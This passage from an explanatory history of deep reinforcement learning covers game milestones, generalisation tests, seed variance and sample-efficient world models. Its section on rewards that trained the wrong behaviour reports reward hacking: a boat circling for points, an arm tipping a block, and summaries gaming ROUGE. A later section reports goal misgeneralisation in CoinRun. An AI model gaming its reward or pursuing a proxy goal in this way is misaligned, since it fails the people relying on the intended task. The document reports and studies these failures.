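OpenAI gave the figure of 45,000 years when it announced the victory over OG. Berner and colleagues reported that training processed about two million frames every two seconds. Over 180 days, that comes to about 16,000 years of play if a "frame" is one frame of the game, or 66,000 if it is one decision by the agent. The figure of 200 years for AlphaStar is for an early version that beat two professionals. The Grandmaster version trained for 44 days, so its total was probably higher.

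AlphaGo Zero used its simulator more than the number of games suggests. At roughly 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, it ran about a trillion simulations in those three days.

The human player in the Atari experiments had practised each game for about two hours. DQN practised more than 450 times as long as the human, and Rainbow needed about 40 times as long as the human to reach the median human level. A Go professional who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played roughly 90 times as many. A person who has played Dota for 20,000 hours, or a little over two years without a break, has played about 1/20,000 as much as OpenAI Five.

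These ratios leave out most of what a person brings to the game. Evolution has shaped human vision, movement and learning over hundreds of millions of years. An adult who sees Montezuma's Revenge for the first time also knows that keys open doors, ladders are for climbing and skulls suggest danger. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by altering a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked or behaved in familiar ways. Players took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version.

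That accounts for a good part of the gap on Atari, though a person's 20 minutes of practice is still far less than Rainbow's 83 hours. The table also understates how much training the machines needed. AlphaStar's 200 years exclude the human games it copied, and none of the totals include the trial runs researchers used to choose the settings.

### What people expected to follow

DeepMind and OpenAI presented these games as steps towards general intelligence. In 2015, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described DQN as the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent. OpenAI's June 2016 list of technical goals included a robot that could do basic housework and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games.

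AlphaGo Zero raised hopes further because it learned without human examples. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that programs based on reinforcement learning could do much better than those relying on human expertise. The news report *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* said that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought AlphaGo Zero was "good enough to make some real progress on some real problems", and mentioned protein folding and new materials. DeepMind later made great progress on protein folding, but with AlphaFold, which relied mainly on supervised learning from protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades.

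A lot of money followed. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about a month after the first Atari paper, for a reported £400 million. By 2018, DeepMind was spending nearly that much a year on staff and related costs. OpenAI started in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, three months after the Dota match. Not all of this money was for reinforcement learning, since both companies also worked on other methods, and OpenAI had already built its early language models. But Irpan, who worked in the field, thought that reinforcement learning resembled general intelligence, and that this was the kind of dream that attracted billions.

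### Why games suited the method

A game program is a perfect simulator of itself, so an agent that trains in it is practising the real task, whereas a robot trained in simulation still has to cope with the physical world. The simulator is also easy to copy and can often run faster than real time. OpenAI fitted 45,000 years of play into ten months by running a huge number of games at once. It ran each game at about half normal speed because that let it run more than twice as many. If an agent can also use an exact simulator to search, searching may work better than learning. Irpan pointed out that a standard tree search using the Atari emulator easily outscored DQN.

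Games also come with a score or a winner, so nobody has to judge each attempt. The program can lose and start again without causing harm, whereas a car crash or a failed medical treatment cannot be undone.

Self-play also gives a beginner wins to learn from. In the task of 20 correct choices, a beginner almost never succeeds. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, even if both play at random. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the games stay close enough for the results to be informative. This helps to explain why a program could beat the world's best Go players before DQN's successors could reliably play Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game with no opponent to adjust the difficulty.

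Berner and colleagues similarly expected their method to work on any two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that a computer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Very few jobs meet these conditions, although many games do.

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. Agents received the screen image as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a single agent could use its experience with some programs to learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

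Universe lacked many of Atari's conveniences. Its programs ran in real time, so researchers could speed up training only by running more copies at once. For many games, the software had to read the score off the screen. On a web task such as booking a flight, an agent that clicked at random might never complete the form and earn a reward.

OpenAI later abandoned Universe and directed users to Gym Retro, its 2018 collection of old console games, which again offered fast simulators and scores that software could read from the game's memory. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, said in 2022 that Universe had come too early. Its agents started with no prior knowledge and had to find rewards by chance, and he thought a new attempt should begin with a language model that could already recognise the purpose of a booking form.

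## Tests of generalisation and reliability, 2017 to 2022

In February 2018, about a year before the victories in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, Irpan published a long list of problems with reinforcement learning. Irpan trained robots at the research group Google Brain. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan told them it couldn't, and thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

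Irpan's first complaint was that training took too much experience. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even when the program could read their joint positions directly. Planning with the physics simulator controlled similar robots about as well without any training, on a computer from 2012. Irpan also complained that rewards were hard to write, and that agents settled into bad habits, learned one environment instead of a general skill, and sometimes failed purely by chance.

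Irpan still expected the field to succeed in the end, and hoped for progress from faster computers, learned models of the environment, rewards learned from human ratings, and prior knowledge from other tasks. Another hope was to train a system by supervised learning first and use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune it, as the first AlphaGo had done. Irpan also suspected that harder, more varied environments might make learning easier, because a policy could no longer succeed by overfitting to one of them.

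Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of these problems. They needed less experience, could learn from recorded data, and could use human preferences when nobody had written a reward. Tessler used "works" to mean that agents now found good solutions consistently, whereas a few years earlier some runs of an algorithm would succeed while many failed completely. Tessler acknowledged that this was a modest threshold, and an agent can meet it while being useless outside its training environment.

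### Rewards that trained the wrong behaviour

Irpan's best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

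In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. To encourage it to lift the red block, they rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face. In some runs the arm instead tipped the block over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the block.

Salesforce, a software company, used reinforcement learning to train a program to summarise news articles. The reward was ROUGE, an automatic score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The program got the highest ROUGE score of those the company tested, but its summaries broke off in the middle of sentences, so Salesforce used a different program.

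Irpan also heard of an agent that was supposed to cross a room but learned to walk out of bounds. Leaving ended the episode with a reward of 0, which was better than the penalties it usually collected by staying, since it rarely earned the positive reward.

Rewarding only the finished task, such as a completed stack, removes the loophole but often makes the reward too sparse to learn from. The alternative is to keep adding terms to the reward and adjusting their weights until the behaviour looks right. Irpan had done this and found it unsatisfying, because he learned nothing that helped with the next task.

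In Irpan's experience, though, reward hacking was less common than failure to explore. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forwards. In one run it learned to push itself along on its back. Irpan guessed that it first found that falling forwards was better than standing still, then that pushing harder turned the fall into a flip and earned slightly more. Once it was flipping every time, sliding on its back would have been easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would have earned more, so the reward was not at fault.

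### Small changes to a familiar game

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested whether an agent that had learned Breakout could play slightly altered versions of it. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, put a solid wall in the middle of the screen, or made the bricks jump to a new place when hit. In a fourth version, the player had to keep three balls in the air.

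The tests used A3C, a DeepMind method that trains a policy and a value function on many copies of a game at once. The A3C agents trained on standard Breakout and then played altered versions of the game with no further learning. One agent received only the image, and another also received labels showing which pixels belonged to the ball, the bricks and each part of the paddle.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, with object labels | Schema Network |
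|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that move when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues' own system, the Schema Network, learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and then planned backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Those rules still held when the layout changed, so the system could make a new plan. It scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, and at least as much when the paddle was moved.

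The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues did not record A3C's score on standard Breakout, so the exact drop in its score is unknown. They also trained it for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of DQN's training. But another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They trained both systems on randomly scattered bricks of eight colours, two of which deducted a point. They then put all the good bricks on one side of the screen and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side, while A3C showed no preference.

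A new opponent could make a trained agent perform worse, just as a new layout could. Irpan describes an experiment in which Marc Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, repeating the training five times with different random numbers. Agents trained together chased and shot each other, but this behaviour broke down when the researchers paired agents from different runs. Irpan had seen a similar problem in a simple two-player game with a known perfect strategy, where an agent trained against a perfect opponent did well against it but worse against an imperfect one.

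Moving between whole games was harder still. In 2016 Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind took networks that had learned one Atari game and trained them on another. The earlier training often helped, but for some pairs of games the agent did worse than one trained from scratch. Another DeepMind team, led by Yee Whye Teh, reported in 2017 that when a network was trained on several tasks at once, the updates for different tasks often pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions, so that learning could be less efficient than learning each task alone.

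Rusu's team found a partial solution, progressive networks, which freeze the old network and add a new one for each task that can use the old one's features. This preserves the old skills, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

### How many levels an agent needs

The Breakout agents had trained on a single layout, so their failure on others is perhaps unsurprising. Other researchers asked how much variety an agent needed in training. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of computer-generated mazes and found that the agents could memorise large numbers of them. Researchers had hoped to prevent memorisation by starting the agent from random positions or by sometimes repeating its last action in place of the one it chose, but often neither method worked.

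Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure generalisation. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. The computer can generate billions of levels. The OpenAI team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of their experience differed. An agent with 100 levels played each one thousands of times, while the agent with an unlimited supply played about two million levels, nearly all of them once.

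The experiments used two networks, a small one of the kind used in DQN and a deeper one called IMPALA. The figures are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
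| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to come close to its best performance, and the smaller one needed more than 16,000. Mazes required even more training examples. With 1,000 training mazes, agents solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues thought generalising was harder for an agent that sees only the squares around it, because it also has to remember where it has been.

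Cobbe's team trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tried three standard remedies from supervised learning. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network, and covered parts of the screen with coloured rectangles. Each improved results on new levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped even more, although Zhang's team had found that added randomness often failed. Cobbe's team expected the benefit to vary a lot from one environment to another.

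CoinRun was only one simple game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games. The agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap.

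In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated the way Atari agents learn. They gave the agents the same levels in the same order in every episode, rather than random levels, and ended the episode when the agent failed. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels. When the team shuffled the order, the agents performed so badly that the team concluded they had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general. A rising score on a fixed series of levels therefore does not show that an agent has learned to play.

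In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels. The opposite usually happens in supervised learning. Cobbe's team thought that easy levels taught skills the agent could use on hard ones, which fits Irpan's suspicion about varied environments. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while the small DQN-style network almost completely failed to train.

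Overfitting is less severe where levels differ in simpler ways. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Amy Zhang, Nicolas Ballas and Joelle Pineau found that agents trained on simulated control tasks generalised well once the training data were diverse enough. They suggested that these simulations contain few misleading patterns for a network to pick up. Agents overfitted more when the researchers used natural images.

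### Why more practice on the same levels does not help

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argued that reinforcement learning has a problem with generalisation beyond the overfitting that also affects supervised learning. Even a network that generalises as well as possible may learn the wrong strategy for new levels, because the best strategy for a familiar level can work badly on an unfamiliar one.

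Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads all their maps perfectly, so using the map earns more reward than looking through the windows, and the robot learns to rely on it. In a new zoo, it may read the map correctly only 80% of the time, so looking through the windows would have been better. More practice in the same zoos only strengthens its preference for the map.

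They demonstrated this with an image-labelling task. An agent guesses what item of clothing a picture shows. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture until it gets it right. A DQN agent learned to label the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so it had never needed a second one. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess.

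Suppose the evidence available to an agent makes a picture 80% likely to show a shirt and 20% likely to show a coat, and the agent has up to 20 guesses. If it always guesses "shirt", it averages four wrong guesses per picture. If it switches to "coat" after one mistake, it averages 0.2. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and averages about 0.8 wrong guesses. On the training pictures, where the agent has learned every answer, all three strategies could score perfectly, so training does not favour the better ones.

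When the agent gets only one guess per picture, as in ordinary supervised learning, its best choice is the most likely label, whether or not the agent is certain. Uncertainty changes the best strategy only when the agent can act several times and learn from the results.

The formal version uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. A new maze may be fully visible on the screen, but an agent with limited training does not know which of many possible rules connects what it sees to the right move. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*, because the missing information is knowledge the agent lacks, and nothing in the maze is hidden. At the start of each episode, chance picks one environment M from all those consistent with the training data D, and the agent is not told which.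 The expected score of a policy π in new situations is then its average over those environments:

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

Here J_M(π) is the return that the policy earns in environment M. The equation holds if the agent's initial beliefs about the possible environments are right. Ordinary training finds the policy that does best on the training levels, but that policy can have a far lower average return than the best cautious policy. The best policy for new levels may even take actions that would be wrong in every possible environment, such as looking through the zoo's windows, which is never the best plan for someone who knows where the otters are.

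Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 50 Procgen mazes and tested it on new ones. Its score on the new mazes fell during training, and the final policy did worse on them than the random policy it had started from. An agent that plays more episodes on the same 50 mazes learns more about those mazes but very little about others.

Their alternative, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. When the policies disagree about a new level, the combined policy may try any of several actions instead of committing to one. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games, tied in the fourth, and avoided the decline with 50 mazes. Just adding randomness is less dependable, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. That may be why Zhang's and Cobbe's teams got such different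 results from it.

LEEP is only a rough approximation because it uses four policies to represent every possibility. Training on new levels addresses the problem more directly, as the CoinRun results show, but only where someone can generate thousands of them.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also keep its skills on a new level but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the far right. They trained agents to play the normal game well, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

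Langosco's team called this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a maze game, agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agents with more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they could not use.

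A better reward would have fixed the problem in the boat race, but CoinRun's reward already describes the task correctly. If the coin is always at the far right in the training levels, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to get the coin or to go to the far right. There is no difference in reward to separate the two goals, however long the agent trains on those levels.

Cobbe's test would not reveal the mistake either, because its new levels also had the coin at the far right. An agent that solved 98% of them might have learned to reach the coin or just to reach the far right. Langosco's team found that placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. But a designer first has to notice that the coin is always in the same position. That is easy in CoinRun and much harder in a complicated task, where many features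 may coincide in training.

### Luck, settings and simpler methods

All these comparisons assume that a score reflects the method that produced it. Irpan's results on Pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks, cast doubt on this. In Pendulum, an agent must balance a rod upright and gets more reward the closer the rod is to vertical. After fixing every bug, Irpan ran the same program ten times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the program's random choices. Seven runs worked and three failed, a failure rate that Irpan says still counts as working in this field.

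If an algorithm fails 30% of the time, a five-run test will show no failures about 17% of the time, and three or more failures about 16% of the time. A researcher who tests two equally reliable algorithms five times each could therefore easily conclude that one is much better than the other.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they looked like the results of different algorithms. The researchers also found that multiplying every reward by a constant could change performance significantly, although this doesn't change which policy is best. Different implementations of the same algorithm also got different results with the same settings.

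Chance matters so much because the agent collects its own data, so small differences at the start can decide the whole run. An agent that happens to find some reward early collects better data and improves faster, while one that finds none keeps collecting useless data and increasingly predicts that nothing it tries will work.

Settings can matter as much as the algorithm. In 2021 Johan Obando-Ceron and Pablo Samuel Castro improved DQN significantly just by replacing its optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. Earlier reports had described another algorithm, TD3, as failing completely on a simulated humanoid robot, but with a little tuning Tessler got results close to the best published ones. Tessler also found that the usual discount factor of 0.99 was best for TD3 on a simulated hopping robot but too low for a swimming one. An agent with that factor plans roughly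 100 steps ahead, which was evidently not far enough for the swimmer. A researcher who tunes a new algorithm carefully but leaves the old one on its default settings can report an improvement that comes only from the tuning.

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues tested whether the standard simulated robot tasks needed deep networks. They trained much simpler policies, including some whose actions were just weighted sums of the robot's measurements, and these performed about as well as the best deep networks. All the policies were "remarkably brittle" when something disturbed the robot, and the deep ones were no more robust than the rest. Training under more varied conditions to improve robustness did not give deep networks a clear advantage either.

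In 2018 Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht simplified the learning rule as well. Their program made random changes to the weights of such a policy, tested each change and its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever earned more reward. Pollack and Blair had used a similar hill-climbing method for backgammon. The program matched the best methods of the time on the standard simulated robots and used at least 15 times less computing. Mania's team also ran it with 100 random seeds and found that results still varied widely from seed to seed.

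These results come from robot tasks in which the program receives joint positions and speeds as numbers. A weighted sum is unlikely to play Atari well, where the input is pixels. But researchers had been using the robot tasks to argue for new deep learning methods, and success on a task that a weighted sum can solve is weak evidence for those methods.

In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues examined how researchers summarise Atari results. Most papers ran each algorithm only a few times per game and reported a single average or median. Agarwal's team ran several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and found that some rankings in earlier papers were far less certain than they had appeared.

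The choice of summary statistic also mattered. DQN's 2013 scores of 560% on Breakout and 6% on Seaquest average 283%, which suggests superhuman play even though the agent was far below human level on Seaquest. A median can be too insensitive to extreme scores, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. Agarwal's team recommended reporting the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest, along with a range showing how much the result might change if someone repeated the experiment.

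### What is still unsettled

Even with better statistics, showing that one algorithm beats another on a given set of tasks doesn't show that it will win on a different set. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared algorithms on several versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the choice of version could drastically change how good an algorithm looked. Similarly, Korkmaz found in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the ranking of algorithms with little training data does not reliably predict their ranking with a lot.

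Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that researchers still rely on variants of PPO, about ten years after its invention, because they have no agreed way to identify the better algorithms that probably exist. Most people don't care about Atari scores for their own sake, but hope that whatever improved the scores will also help with some other problem, which the paper usually doesn't name. Each paper therefore makes a claim about generalisation, but its experiments provide very little evidence for it.

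PPO has worked in games, robotics and language models, so people trust it to work on the next problem. A new algorithm with good benchmark scores has no such record, and readers tend to ignore the scores and take away only the idea. Vinitsky observes that the few newer techniques in common use each became known through a major success, and that some of them may make results worse elsewhere.

Vinitsky offers no experiment to show that better algorithms are going unnoticed, and PPO may survive because the alternatives are not much better. Procgen provides some evidence for each view. PPO performed far more consistently than Rainbow across the 16 games, but Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. Rainbow had barely learned with its usual settings, so the result depended on how much effort Cobbe's team put into making it work.

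Computer vision had an easier time because its main benchmark, a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, closely resembled the problems people wanted to solve. Vinitsky doubts that reinforcement learning will find an equivalent, since its methods are supposed to work on everything. Vinitsky suggests testing algorithms on a very large number of environments and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best. Even 50 random seeds may be too few for a reliable comparison, so this would be practical only with very fast simulators. Such simulators also favour algorithms that learn from large amounts of new experience over those that make more use of each step.

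## Attempts to need less experience, and the move to robots and industry, 2018 to 2026

Fast simulators made it easy to ignore how much experience reinforcement learning used. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that between 2015 and 2020 the training used by the most ambitious Atari projects grew from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to almost 48 years. The algorithms also became more efficient, with the number of frames needed to match DQN's median score halving about every 11 months. But Dorner attributed roughly half of the progress in the best scores to the extra play.

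Outside games, extra practice is often slow, expensive or dangerous. Researchers could try to make a system learn more from each step of real experience, or build a simulator to train it in and hope that the skill carried over to the real world.

### Replay, world models and planning

The simplest way to learn more from each step of play is to train on it more often. DQN made one update for every four steps, with 32 stored steps in each update, so it used each step about eight times on average. Researchers call the number of updates per step the *replay ratio*, and DQN's was 0.25. Raising the ratio helps only up to a point, because the network starts to overfit to its early experience.

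Another way is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after an action. The agent can then practise inside the model instead of the real environment. It can also *plan*, which means trying out sequences of actions in the model before choosing one. AlphaZero planned with the exact rules of its game, but a world model has to learn the rules from experience, and its mistakes accumulate. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right, and less than a 1% chance of getting 500 right.

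### Two hours of Atari

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues limited their agents to 100,000 steps of play on each of 26 Atari games. This is about two hours per game, as long as the human tester had practised. The setup became a standard benchmark called Atari 100k. The 26 games exclude Montezuma's Revenge and others where exploration is very hard.

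The SimPLe program played about 6,400 steps of the real game, trained its world model on what it had seen, and used PPO to improve its policy inside the model. It repeated this cycle 15 times. In total it took 15.2 million imagined steps, about 150 for every real one. To stop errors from building up, it typically began a new imagined sequence every 50 steps, starting from a screen it had seen in the real game.

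SimPLe looked much more efficient than a version of Rainbow that Kaiser's team had tuned for a million steps of play. When other researchers tuned Rainbow for 100,000 steps, each method did better on 13 of the 26 games, so the comparison no longer showed that a world model helped.

The stronger evidence came from EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The table shows scores on the 26 games, where 100% is human level. BBF's figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), and the others from Ye and colleagues.

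| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| SPR | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2 hours | 225% | 92% |
| DQN | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans like AlphaZero but learns its own model of the game. MuZero turns the current screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and predicts how that state will change instead of predicting whole screens. Its model learns only from rewards, value estimates and search results, which is too little information with only two hours of play.

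Ye and colleagues made three changes in EfficientZero, two of which affect what it learns to predict. It compares its prediction of the next hidden state with the hidden state it computes from the real next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of a single reward. It also predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, a player who isn't moving can tell that the ball will get past, but not on exactly which frame.

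The third change deals with old data. A recording of early play shows the rewards that a worse policy earned, so it is a poor guide to what the current policy would get. EfficientZero uses only the first l recorded rewards, with a smaller l for older recordings, and then runs a new search in its model from the state reached at that point. The target for the value estimate is:

z = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ₋₁ + γˡv

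Here v is the value from the new search. Without the first change, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 194% to 88%. Removing either of the other two changes alone lowered it to about 148%.

EfficientZero's mean score was high, but it beat the human on only 14 of the 26 games and did far worse on some of the others. It scored 414 on Breakout, against 30.5 for the human, but 1,100 on Seaquest, against about 42,000. On Private Eye, which requires a lot of exploration, it scored 97 and the human nearly 70,000.

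### Counting imagined play

EfficientZero's two hours count only the steps it took in the real game. Its settings allow a rough estimate of the steps it imagined in its model. It made 120,000 updates, each with 256 stored positions, and ran a search of 50 simulations for almost every position. Even with only one search per position, that comes to about 1.5 billion imagined steps, or 15,000 for each real one, which would take more than three years at the speed of the real game.

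EfficientZero resembles someone who spends an afternoon at a chessboard learning the rules, then learns to play well by playing games in their head for three years. The comparison is imperfect because EfficientZero's imagined steps are short branches from positions it had already met, and many of them overlap. A contributor to the online discussion *Misc questions about EfficientZero* described the program as a tiny model combined with an enormous amount of planning.

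The 100,000 real steps are the relevant count if real steps wear out a robot and imagined ones only use electricity. But leaving out the 1.5 billion imagined steps is misleading when comparing how quickly the program and a person learn. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the person's prior knowledge, since EfficientZero starts with random weights. People may also rehearse a game without noticing, and nobody can count those steps.

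### The same result without a world model

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got similar results with BBF, a descendant of DQN that neither plans nor trains in a model. BBF makes eight updates per step of play, so it uses each step about 256 times on average. To prevent overfitting, it partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, replacing the last layers' weights with random ones and moving the earlier layers' weights halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored experience, so it can relearn quickly.

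BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's. Enlarging only the network of an earlier agent, SR-SPR, had made its performance collapse. BBF could use the extra capacity because of its resets, a penalty on large weights, and an extra task of predicting its own future hidden states, similar to EfficientZero's first change. After each reset, BBF bootstraps from ten steps ahead, which spreads rewards quickly, then gradually shortens the distance to three steps, which is more accurate.

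BBF trained in 10 hours on half of one graphics processor, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores. On 29 Atari games outside the 26-game benchmark, BBF roughly matched a DQN that had 500 times as much data, so it was not just exploiting the benchmark games. But those 29 games were harder, and no agent had yet reached human level on all 26 benchmark games with so little play.

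Progress since then has been modest. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox still used BBF as the standard to beat in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. With two updates per step, BBF had an interquartile mean of 84%. Averaging the estimates of five BBF networks raised this to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. A single network five times as large did worse than the original, at 72%, and took 14 times as much computation.

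Most of these agents learn each game separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that one model shared across all 26 games reached 110% of the human score, close to the 114% of STORM, an earlier method with a separate model for each game. Sharing a model saves storage, but the experiment does not test whether the model can play a game it has not practised.

### How good are the world models?

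In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that plays well after practising in a world model has an accurate model. They trained five such agents on Pong, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

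| World model | Original agent | New agent trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an outside policy played inside the models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues think the models may work mainly by producing variations on recent real play. As the original agent improves, it keeps collecting new data that correct the model in the situations it now meets, but a new policy in a frozen model gets no such corrections. When Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training and let the original policies continue, two of the five agents clearly got worse, so the lack of corrections explains only part of the gap. They trained each original agent only once, but four of the methods showed a similar gap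 on most of the 26 Atari games.

Making the models focus more on the ball helped in four cases out of five, though the best resulting policy still averaged −1. A ball covers so few pixels that a model can predict almost the whole screen correctly and still lose the ball, a problem Kaiser's team had also met in 2019.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is better known for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make increasingly better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. A practised player can do this in about 20 minutes.

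DreamerV3 learns a compact world model and trains its policy on short imagined sequences. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks. Its designers helped by rewarding each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, letting it craft items with a single action, and making blocks break faster. It trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

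In 2025 Hafner's team introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. It learned a world model and an initial policy from the recordings, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. Using mouse and keyboard controls, it made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29% of its attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%.

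Those numbers are low, but the policy improved inside a frozen model and still worked in the real game, which the new policies in Lu's experiment mostly failed to do. One likely reason is that 2,500 hours of play by many people cover far more situations than two hours by one learning agent. Dreamer 4 also began by imitating people, so it did not have to discover the whole sequence of tools by chance. It needed far less new experience only because people had already supplied those 2,500 hours of play.

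### Simulating more: OpenAI's robot hand

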